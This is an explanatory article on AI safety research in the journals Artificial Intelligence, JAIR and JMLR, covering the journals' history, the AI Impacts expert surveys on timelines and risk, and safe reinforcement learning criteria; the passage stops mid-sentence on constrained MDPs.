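# Safety research in the Artificial Intelligence journal, JAIR and JMLR

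## The three journals and what counts as safety work in them

*Artificial Intelligence* (AIJ), the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) are peer-reviewed computer science journals. AIJ dates from 1970, JAIR from 1993 and JMLR from 2000. Most of their papers are about making AI work better, in areas such as search, planning, logic and learning algorithms. They have also published a small amount of AI safety research, meaning work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable.

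Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Some safety work is not alignment work, though people often use the two words as synonyms. A company that cuts a system off from the internet in case its aims are bad is doing safety work but not alignment work, because the system's aims stay the same. Stopping a criminal from using an obedient system to plan an attack isn't alignment work either, because the system already does what its user intends.

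### Who founded the journals and who pays for them

AIJ grew from one volume of 300 pages in 1970 to six volumes and almost 2,400 pages a year by 1991, according to Bobrow (1993), in *Artificial intelligence in perspective*. The commercial publisher Elsevier publishes it monthly but does not choose the papers. Under a contract that AIJ's *Organization and Governance* describes, a division of IJCAI, the body behind the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, receives and reviews submissions and passes the accepted ones to Elsevier. AIJ's *Call for Papers* lists sixteen areas as examples of what the editors want, from heuristic search to robotics. The list includes "Ethical AI" but has no separate entry for safety.

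Libraries supply much of the journal's money, since Elsevier sells institutions subscriptions to *Artificial Intelligence* (AIJ) through its ScienceDirect platform. AIJ's *About the Artificial Intelligence Journal* states that articles are available free of charge, and IJCAI explains that an agreement with Elsevier gives free personal access to readers whose institution does not subscribe. Elsevier also finances the editorial board, which has about $160,000 a year to spend on promoting AI research, mostly through open calls for proposals.

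Steven Minton, an AI researcher, conceived JAIR in 1992 with help from a group of colleagues. It opened for submissions in June 1993 and published its first article that August. It was free to read and one of the first scientific journals on the web. Under the editorial charter it still displays, JAIR aims to get important results quickly to AI researchers everywhere, and it takes papers from all areas of the field. The founders called the journal "budgetless". According to JAIR's history page, individuals and scientific organisations donated labour, server space and occasionally cash as needed, and the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) paid the legal costs of starting up.

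The AI Access Foundation, a tax-exempt American charity, now publishes JAIR, and authors pay nothing to submit or publish, according to the journal's *FAQ*. Donated labour has not covered all of the journal's costs, and the foundation's *JAIR Sustainability Campaign* set out to raise $500,000. By May 2025 the campaign's page showed three gifts, with $150,000 from AAAI making up nearly all of the money raised.

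Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), modelled JMLR on JAIR when she started it in 2000. She wanted a free journal devoted to machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems improve from data. The leading journal in the field was then *Machine Learning*, which the Dutch firm Kluwer owned and sold to institutions for $1,050 a year. On 8 October 2001, forty members of its editorial board announced their resignations in a letter that Jordan circulated to other researchers (*Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, 2001). They complained that the subscription shut out researchers who could not pay and that authors received none of the revenue. JMLR put every article online for free and left the copyright with the author.

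Robert Holte, who edited *Machine Learning*, disputed the main charge. Five days later, he replied in *Machine Learning journal* (Holte, 2001) that the journal's articles were already universally accessible in electronic form and that authors could pass individual copies to students and colleagues. But the right to share was limited, because Kluwer forbade authors to post their articles on personal web pages until after the resignations, according to a *Boston Globe* report from that November that JMLR reprints in its history. The rebels made up about two-thirds of the board, according to the same report.

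JMLR was founded before the walkout, though later accounts sometimes make the walkout its origin. *An efficient journal* (Shieber, 2012) says the board resigned in order to set up the new journal, but Shieber himself dates JMLR's first papers to October 2000, a year before the letter. A news report from the time, *The future's bright, the future's online* (Gavaghan, 2001), puts the founding in spring 2000. The resignations moved the field's senior people, and with them its prestige, to JMLR. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell all signed the letter. Each of them would later warn in public about the dangers of advanced AI, but the 2001 letter is only about access and prices.

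Shieber is a better source on the money, though he notes that he owned the small press that sold JMLR's paper edition. He put the journal's direct costs over its first twelve years at about $6.50 an article. That excludes the labour of editors and reviewers, by far the largest input, and was possible partly because MIT supplied the web server. The arrangement had changed little ten years later. *Retrospectives from 20 Years of JMLR* (Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues, 2022) counts 1,938 active reviewers and 133 action editors for the 290 papers of 2021, and only one paid job, that of a part-time editorial assistant. A safety researcher with no grant can publish in JAIR or JMLR without paying a fee, and also in AIJ, where subscriptions can cover an article.

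AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, whereas in most sciences a conference talk only previews work that will appear in a journal. The large annual AI conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, referee full papers, publish them in proceedings, and have at least as much standing as journals. A conference paper has a fixed deadline, a tight page limit and normally one round of review, with a short chance for the authors to respond. A journal article can be submitted at any time, run much longer, and be revised after review. At JMLR, for instance, an action editor finds two or three reviewers and may then accept the paper, reject it, ask for small changes, or reject it while encouraging a reworked version. The journal process is slower, often by many months. Authors therefore tend to use journals for extended versions of conference papers, for surveys, and for arguments too long for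 a conference paper. JMLR has also run a series of conference proceedings since 2007, now called PMLR, and older references to "JMLR" sometimes mean that series, which can lead to errors when counting the journal's papers.

### Three senses of safety work

In the narrowest sense, a safety paper is one written because of the risks from advanced AI. In a clear example, published in JAIR in 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued from the theory of computation that no program could reliably keep a superintelligent machine from doing harm. Without the worry about superintelligence, there would have been no reason to write the article.

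Engineers have long studied how to make robots and controllers avoid damage, without considering machines that outwit people. A 2005 JAIR paper by Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki, for example, deals with a real but ordinary industrial danger. Their learning program had to control a tank that feeds a distillation column while keeping the probability of ever reaching an "error state" below a limit the user sets.

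The loosest sense includes general theory that alignment researchers later found useful. In 1998 Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra published an article in AIJ on how an agent should plan when it cannot observe the full state of its surroundings. Researchers call this problem a partially observable Markov decision process. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues modelled a robot that has to work out what a person wants while helping them. They showed that finding the best joint behaviour reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process in which the person's preferences are the unobserved part of the state.

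How much safety work the three journals hold depends on which of these senses one accepts. A list of suitable venues on LessWrong, a web forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, includes only publications related to artificial general intelligence and excludes the safety of narrow systems. That rule leaves out the distillation column and most of the literature on safe control. Nobody has updated the list since 2018, so it is evidence of how the community drew the line then. Counting borrowed theory errs in the other direction, by including too much. Alignment researchers use probability, logic and game theory like everybody else in AI, so a generous enough reader could claim half of AIJ. It also credits a journal's editors with a choice they never made. The authors' motives are a better guide to whether a journal welcomed safety research, though later use helps show whether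 the journal mattered to that research.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

Much of the technical work in these journals uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error which behaviour gets good results. At each step the agent is in some *state*, chooses an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a new state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

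A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard model of such a problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

The agent wants reward over the whole run and not only at the next step. The usual measure is the *expected discounted return*. If r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second and so on, a policy π has the value

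J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the average over everything chance might do, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one that makes J as large as possible.

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes with a parcel. The short route passes a staircase and takes one step, in which the robot delivers the parcel with probability 0.95 and falls down the stairs with probability 0.05. The long route takes two steps and never fails. Delivery earns 10, a fall earns −20, either one ends the run, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The short route is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5. The long route earns nothing on the first step and 10 on the second, so it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the optimal policy is to take it.

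The margin is thin and depends on numbers that a designer picked. If the designer had scored a fall at −5, the short route would be worth 9.25 and the robot would take it, falling once in every twenty deliveries on average. Lowering the discount factor to 0.8, which gives later rewards less weight, would also send the robot past the stairs, even with the fall at −20, because the long route would then be worth only 8. Neither choice would be a malfunction. The calculation also assumes that the robot knows the odds of falling, whereas a robot that has to learn them does so by falling.

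### A hard case

JMLR's best-known article with "safe" in its title, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), does not fit neatly into any one of the three senses. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" while the agent learns, after deployment, or both. They sort the methods into those that change what the agent maximises and those that change how it explores.

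This work aims to prevent damage in control tasks. The definition would cover the delivery robot and the distillation column, regardless of how capable the agent is. It may be even wider, because "and/or" admits problems in which only reasonable performance is at stake. A trading program that avoids wild swings in its returns would therefore qualify, even though nobody stands to get hurt.

The survey also belongs to the alignment literature because of how it was used. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues that many later safety researchers took as a starting point, referred readers to the survey for existing work on safe exploration. A paper can therefore fit more than one of the three senses, since the first two depend on why somebody wrote it and the third on who used it afterwards. It makes sense to record separately that García and Fernández wrote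 about damage in general and that people worried about advanced AI used their survey.

The survey is AI safety research on the broad definition, since a learning controller is an AI system and a wrecked robot is one of its risks, but it is mostly not alignment research. A constraint against falling helps only if someone has thought of the stairs and can say how bad a fall would be. If the designer gives an accident a reward of −5 when it should be −50, a robot that maximises its return perfectly will still take the short route. Alignment researchers are concerned above all with this gap between what the designer wrote and what the designer wanted, and the same gap can arise with a safety constraint, because the designer has to write that correctly too.

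## Surveys of what AI researchers expect

JAIR's best-known contribution to the debate about AI risk is a pair of papers in which Katja Grace and her collaborators report surveys of AI researchers. The surveys asked how soon machines would outdo people at everything, and how good or bad the result would be. Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Her team first ran the survey in 2016, and JAIR published the results in 2018 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. The preprint was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to Grace (2025) in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*.

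The team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report both rounds together in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. JAIR published that paper in its survey track 21 months after the preprint. A fourth round followed in December 2024, and AI Impacts released it on its own site in September 2026. The Hungarian business news outlet *Portfolio* gave the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts describes the fourth round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

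In 2021 JAIR also published *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had worked on the 2016 survey, with Markus Anderljung and others. In 2019 they wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 (about 20%) took part. These researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations to steer AI in the public interest, and little in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. They overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military work such as logistics software. A strong majority wanted AI safety research to be prioritised, and a majority wanted institutions to review papers for possible harms before publication.

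### Who answered

The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to NeurIPS and ICML authors. In 2016, 352 of 1,634 researchers responded (21%). In 2022 the team contacted a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 responded (17%). In 2023 the team invited everyone it could find who had published in the previous year at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in JMLR. The 2023 results, which JAIR published, therefore include answers from JMLR authors. Researchers who had published only in JAIR or AIJ were not invited.

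The 2023 team collected about 21,800 names and found addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. It received 2,778 responses from these, a rate of 15%. To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team first offered $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 or a charitable donation of the same value. It also sent an announcement beforehand and several reminders.

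In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI, but the response rate was 15%. If non-respondents hold different views from respondents, the resulting bias could be large. If every non-respondent would have given a chance below 5%, the true share would be about 9% (0.15 × 0.58 = 0.087). Non-respondents are very unlikely to be that uniform, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on the checks for bias.

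Grace and colleagues point out that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but predicted about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. That only shows that other surveys have the same problem, so the evidence about who took part is more useful.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so it gave worried researchers little more reason to take part than unworried ones. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace calculates that even if the people who left early or skipped the second extinction question were exactly the least worried, the median answer on extinction would still be 5%.

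In her FAQ, Grace also compares respondents by how much they had thought about the subject. About 10% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest, so roughly 10% at most came from the AI safety community. Respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence against the theory that the survey's result came from an excess of worried respondents.

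It is weaker evidence about researchers who consider all such forecasts worthless. They could delete an email about "the future of AI progress" without knowing that it led to questions on extinction, and an analysis of the respondents would miss them. In 2024 the team sent a link to people who declined the survey so they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

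Some of the measured bias is in the opposite direction. People with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and those who responded expected human-level AI sooner and rated the risk higher. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only a tenth of the researchers contacted.

The funding could also have biased the questions, since Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for the 2022 and 2023 rounds, both support work on AI risk. Grace replies that such funding was easy to find, and that much of it went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. The team has put the questions and anonymised data online, along with the analysis plan it preregistered for 2023.

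### Two definitions of human-level AI

The survey defines roughly the same event in two ways. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge whether machines could do the work, whether or not anyone adopted them. They were also told to assume that human science would continue without major disruption.

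Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The FAOL question includes the same two instructions about juries and adoption as the HLMI question. In 2023 the team asked more people about HLMI than about FAOL, and analysed 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the HLMI standard a very high bar because it covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones. An AI that outperformed every scientist and lawyer would not meet it if a human plumber could still do better plumbing. Earlier surveys used an easier test. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, define HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Their respondents in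 2012 and 2013 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 to 2050.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mistakenly pairs Müller and Bostrom's wording with the dates from Grace's survey. A reader would conclude that researchers expect machines to match a typical worker in most jobs by 2047, but Grace's respondents were forecasting something much harder.

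### How the survey turns answers into a date

Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The last period should have been 50 years, as in the other questions, but a mistake in an earlier round made it 40, and the team kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

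Three points say nothing about the years between them, so the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers. They use a gamma distribution, whose density at t years from now is proportional to

t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)

where the shape k and the scale θ are two numbers the analyst can adjust. The curve gives no probability to the past and leaves a long tail into the future. Two numbers cannot usually make a curve pass through three points exactly, so the fit is approximate. It yields a function Fᵢ(t), the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI arriving within t years.

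The analysts then average these functions over all n respondents:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date is the year in which F reaches 0.5. It can differ greatly from the average of the dates at which individual respondents reach 50%.

Take two respondents. Ana gives HLMI a 10% chance within 1.5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 33. Ben thinks everything will take ten times as long, and answers 15, 100 and 332 years. A gamma distribution with k = 1 fits both of them closely:

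Ana: F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/10)

Ben: F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/100)

Ana's median is 10 years and Ben's is 100, so the mean of their medians is 55 years. After 26 years, Ana's probability is 83.5% and Ben's is 16.5%. These average to 50%, so the pooled median is 26 years, less than half the mean of the two medians. Most of that 50% comes from Ana, whose curve rises much faster at first. The pooled curve doesn't reach 90% until year 232, because Ben's probability is still rising slowly long after Ana's is nearly 100%.

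Pooling has the advantage of limiting the effect of extreme answers. Some respondents write "never", which the 2023 analysts coded as 100 million years. If they had averaged the individual dates, one such answer among 1,714 would have made the result about 58,000 years later. In the pooled curve, it counts only as one respondent who sees almost no chance in any period that matters. But other reasonable methods would give other dates, and AI Impacts (2024) has published a report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse these forecasts. Even small choices can change the result. The 2022 date moved from 2059 to 2060 after the team cleaned its data and code.

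### What the researchers expect

The table sets the four rounds side by side. The figures for 2024 are *Portfolio*'s.

| Round | Responses | Response rate | HLMI, 50% chance by | FAOL, 50% chance by | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 70% |
| 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 72% |

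The expected date for HLMI hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The wider choice of venues in 2023 doesn't explain the shift, because NeurIPS and ICML authors gave much the same answers as the full sample. Forecasts for nearer and more specific tasks changed far less. For the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, such as folding laundry and writing a pop song, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their minds more about the distant future than about the next decade, which is odd if new evidence about particular abilities was driving the change.

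About 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Across all respondents, the median probability of such an outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, down from a mean of 14% in 2022. The median in Zhang's 2019 survey was only 2%, but AI Impacts cautions in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that Zhang's survey reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI.

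Each respondent in 2023 also received one of three more direct questions. The first asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 47% of those who answered it gave at least 10%. The second asked for the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and 51% gave at least 10%. The third asked for the probability that AI would cause it within 100 years, and 41% gave at least 10%. In the question everyone received, 38% gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes. Grace and colleagues report these four results in their abstract as a range of 38% to 51%.

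Two of those figures are inconsistent. Loss of control is one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than catastrophe from all causes, yet 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance and only 47% gave catastrophe from all causes that much. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap is small enough to be chance. Even so, a group with settled views should have given a lower figure for the narrower event. Respondents appear to have been expressing a level of worry, which they turned into a number because they had to give one.

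The answers about research priorities depend less on how well respondents estimate probabilities. The share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and has barely changed since.

Support was weaker when the question was about what researchers themselves should work on. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is the central worry of alignment research. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not, in general, consider it more valuable to work on today than those other problems, so a researcher who holds all these views might still never submit an alignment paper to a journal.

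Respondents' top concern was the spread of false information, not extinction. Asked about eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The manipulation of public opinion came second, at 79%. Of those asked, 55% thought that people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

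### How far to trust the forecasts

The form of the question changes the answer considerably. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and filled in the years reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, while those who were given years and filled in the probabilities reached it in 34. Earlier rounds showed the same pattern. The team doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it weights them equally, which gives the published date of 2047. Using only one version would have given 2040 or 2057. This problem affects the trend less than the date, because every round combined the two versions in the same way. Even the longer 2023 estimate, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

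A more serious difficulty is that respondents expect FAOL long after HLMI. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why respondents put it so much later.

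They guess that some FAOL answers may allow for wars or other disasters, since only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Thinking through real jobs may also have brought obstacles to mind, because people who received the FAOL question had just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) added two possibilities from their experience of testing the questions: respondents may picture physical work when they think of an occupation but not when they think of a task, or may answer about when employers will adopt the machines despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

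All of these explanations could be partly right, but none of them establishes which date is more credible. Press reports usually quote only the HLMI date. In its first account of the 2022 results, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts acknowledged that its HLMI forecast was "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation. A fair summary of the 2023 round would include both 2047 and 2116, and the fact that respondents as a group had no consistent view of when machines will overtake people. The 10% dates are closer together, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

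The respondents are also experts in AI, not in forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research in which subject experts forecast poorly. They reply that the average of many rough guesses is often better than the individual guesses, and that AI researchers know the technology and its history. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. In 2023, AI researchers had all just watched ChatGPT become famous, which could have skewed their guesses in the same direction.

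People with good forecasting records have been much less alarmed. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts in the same study. But tournaments score predictions about the next few months or years, so doing well in them is only modest evidence of skill at predicting extinction, for which nobody has a track record.

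Karger's group also found that college graduates who had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who had not. Researchers who typed "5%" may therefore have meant something far smaller. Grace replies in her FAQ that a person who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5, and that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to read as meaning almost zero. Those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Her reply is persuasive for the people who gave the higher numbers but less so for those who gave 1% or 2%, some of whom may have meant much less.

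Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but defends them because they refute the common claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, whether or not the worried researchers are right. The survey shows less clearly what those researchers fear. Its questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Grace notes that some respondents wrote in catastrophes other than extinction. So a headline saying that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction overstates the result.

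### The 2024 round and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The latest round continued the trend towards earlier dates and greater worry. The HLMI date moved another five years earlier, to 2042, according to *Portfolio*. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance. Respondents were still divided on what speed of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

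The response rate fell to 10%, which makes the bias checks from 2023 less reassuring. The survey's authors also think that it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it draws its sample. The answers were about 21 months old when AI Impacts released them.

In a second large survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. This need not contradict the results above, because, as *Portfolio* observes, a person can take a 10% chance of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about other things day to day. The second survey is also not obviously the better guide, since its response rate was 4%, according to Grace.

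*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, describes a standing group of computer scientists, economists and technologists who answer new questions every month, alongside members of the public. A standing panel can show whether the same people change their minds, whereas each round of Grace's survey goes to a new list of authors.

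In June 2026 the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

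The panel's experts are more conservative than the eight-year gap between 2042 and 2050 suggests. Their definition should be easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out physical work. They also answered sixteen months later, after a period of fast progress. The 2050 date assumes that AGI comes this century, so someone who allows a 20% chance that it doesn't would reach even odds overall some years later.

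Part of the difference may come from how the forecasts are combined. The institute reports the median panelist's view, while AI Impacts averages whole curves, which favoured the earlier date in the example of Ana and Ben. The panel also includes economists, who may see obstacles that machine learning researchers overlook, or may know less about what the systems can do. The superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, so forecasting skill does not seem to explain the panel's caution.

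Wording causes problems for the panel too. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected to how the institute had reported a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The institute had presented the answers as the probability of each scenario, but they were about which scenario would best match reality. It agreed to correct the report. The AGI question has a similar complication, since panelists have to predict what most of their colleagues will one day agree on, which is not quite the same as predicting the technology.

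### Checking the milestones

Forecasts of human-level AI cannot be scored yet, but the 2023 survey also asked about 39 specific tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to, so a forecast can come true before anyone has built the system.

Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able, without help, to build a payment processing site from scratch and to fine-tune a language model (give an existing model further training for some purpose). Both now look feasible, so if the forecasts were wrong, the predicted date was too late. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September OpenAI announced a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Each company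 was judging its own product, but a routine fine-tuning job is smaller than the tasks OpenAI describes.

AI has progressed in mathematics much faster than the respondents expected. They gave it a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of today's top mathematics journals within 22 years, by about 2045. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and Lean cannot assess whether a theorem is interesting. If even a few of the papers satisfy the referees of a leading journal, AI will have reached the milestone almost two decades earlier than forecast.

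The forecast for solving a long-standing unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years, or 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven. It is too early to count this milestone as reached, because the institute requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards a prize. In a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

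Respondents expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper in 19 years, or about 2042. The evidence on this task is thin, but it suggests that AI will not get there sooner than forecast. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. Respondents had expected AI to write a good paper in their own field about three years before it could prove publishable theorems, but by October 2026 it had come closer to proving such theorems.

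## Safe reinforcement learning as constraints and risk measures

García and Fernández's JMLR survey divides methods into those that change what the agent maximises and those that change how it explores. The two groups overlap, since an agent with a different objective also explores differently. The survey's definition of the field is still used, and appears word for word in the *Introduction* tutorial for OmniSafe, a software library described in JMLR in 2024.

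Methods that change the objective mostly use a worst-case, risk-sensitive or constrained criterion. To compare them, suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route with an average reward of 10 and a crash probability of 0.05, or a slow route with an average reward of 6 and a crash probability of 0.01. The rewards don't include the harm from a crash, so a robot that maximises expected reward always takes the fast route.

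### Worst cases and variance

Under the worst-case criterion, the best policy is the one whose worst outcome is least bad:

max over π of min over w of E[R | π, w]

Here R is the discounted return and w is any sequence of states and actions that the policy π can produce. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while another always returns 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises the expected return chooses the first policy to gain one extra point on average. An agent that uses the worst-case criterion chooses the second, as most people would.

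The criterion takes no account of how likely the worst outcome is. If a crash does equal harm on both of the robot's routes, it cannot separate them, because the robot can crash on either. Heger also devised a matching version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimated value for each action in each state. His version updates the estimate by

Q(s, a) ← min{ Q(s, a), r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) }

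where s′ is the next state and the inner maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The estimate can fall but never rise, so one freak accident counts against an action for good. When Gaskett tried the algorithm in a simulated world with a cliff, he found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Heger's own softer variant ignores bad outcomes whose probability is below a chosen level. With that level at 0.02, the robot would disregard crashes on the slow route but not on the fast one, and so would choose the slow one.

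A second version of the criterion deals with ignorance rather than bad luck. The designer lists a set P of models of the world that fit the data, and the agent plans for the least favourable one:

max over π of min over p in P of E[R | π, p]

If trials put the fast route's crash probability between 0.03 and 0.08, the agent plans as if it were 0.08. This is easier to defend than preparing for every possible accident, though the result depends on how wide a range of probabilities the designer allows.

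Risk-sensitive criteria trade average return against risk. The oldest kind uses an exponential function:

max over π of (1/β) · log E[exp(βR)]

For small β this is approximately E[R] + (β/2) · Var(R), so a negative β penalises variance and a positive β rewards it. The survey's general definition of risk-sensitive learning is inconsistent with this exponential formula because it makes a positive β the cautious choice. A programmer who applied that definition here would build an agent that seeks out variance.

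A simpler version subtracts a penalty:

max over π of E[R] − βω

where ω is some measure of risk, often the variance of the return, and a positive β now means caution. Variance is a poor measure of danger. It penalises unusually good results as heavily as bad ones, and it can make light of rare disasters.

A policy whose return has no variance can still be dangerous. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) gives an example from the feed tank of a distillation column. The danger lay in the tank level, but the reward depended only on how close the outflow stayed to an ideal rate of 0.8. A controller that held the outflow at 0.8, however full or empty the tank was, got a perfect return on every run. When Geibel and Wysotzki applied an earlier risk-sensitive algorithm to the tank, it learned this policy and kept to it almost regardless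 of how risk-averse they set it to be.

### Constrained MDPs and the Lagrangian method

The constrained criterion can keep danger out of the return altogether. In a constrained MDP, the agent receives a cost cₜ as well as a reward rₜ at each step, and has to solve

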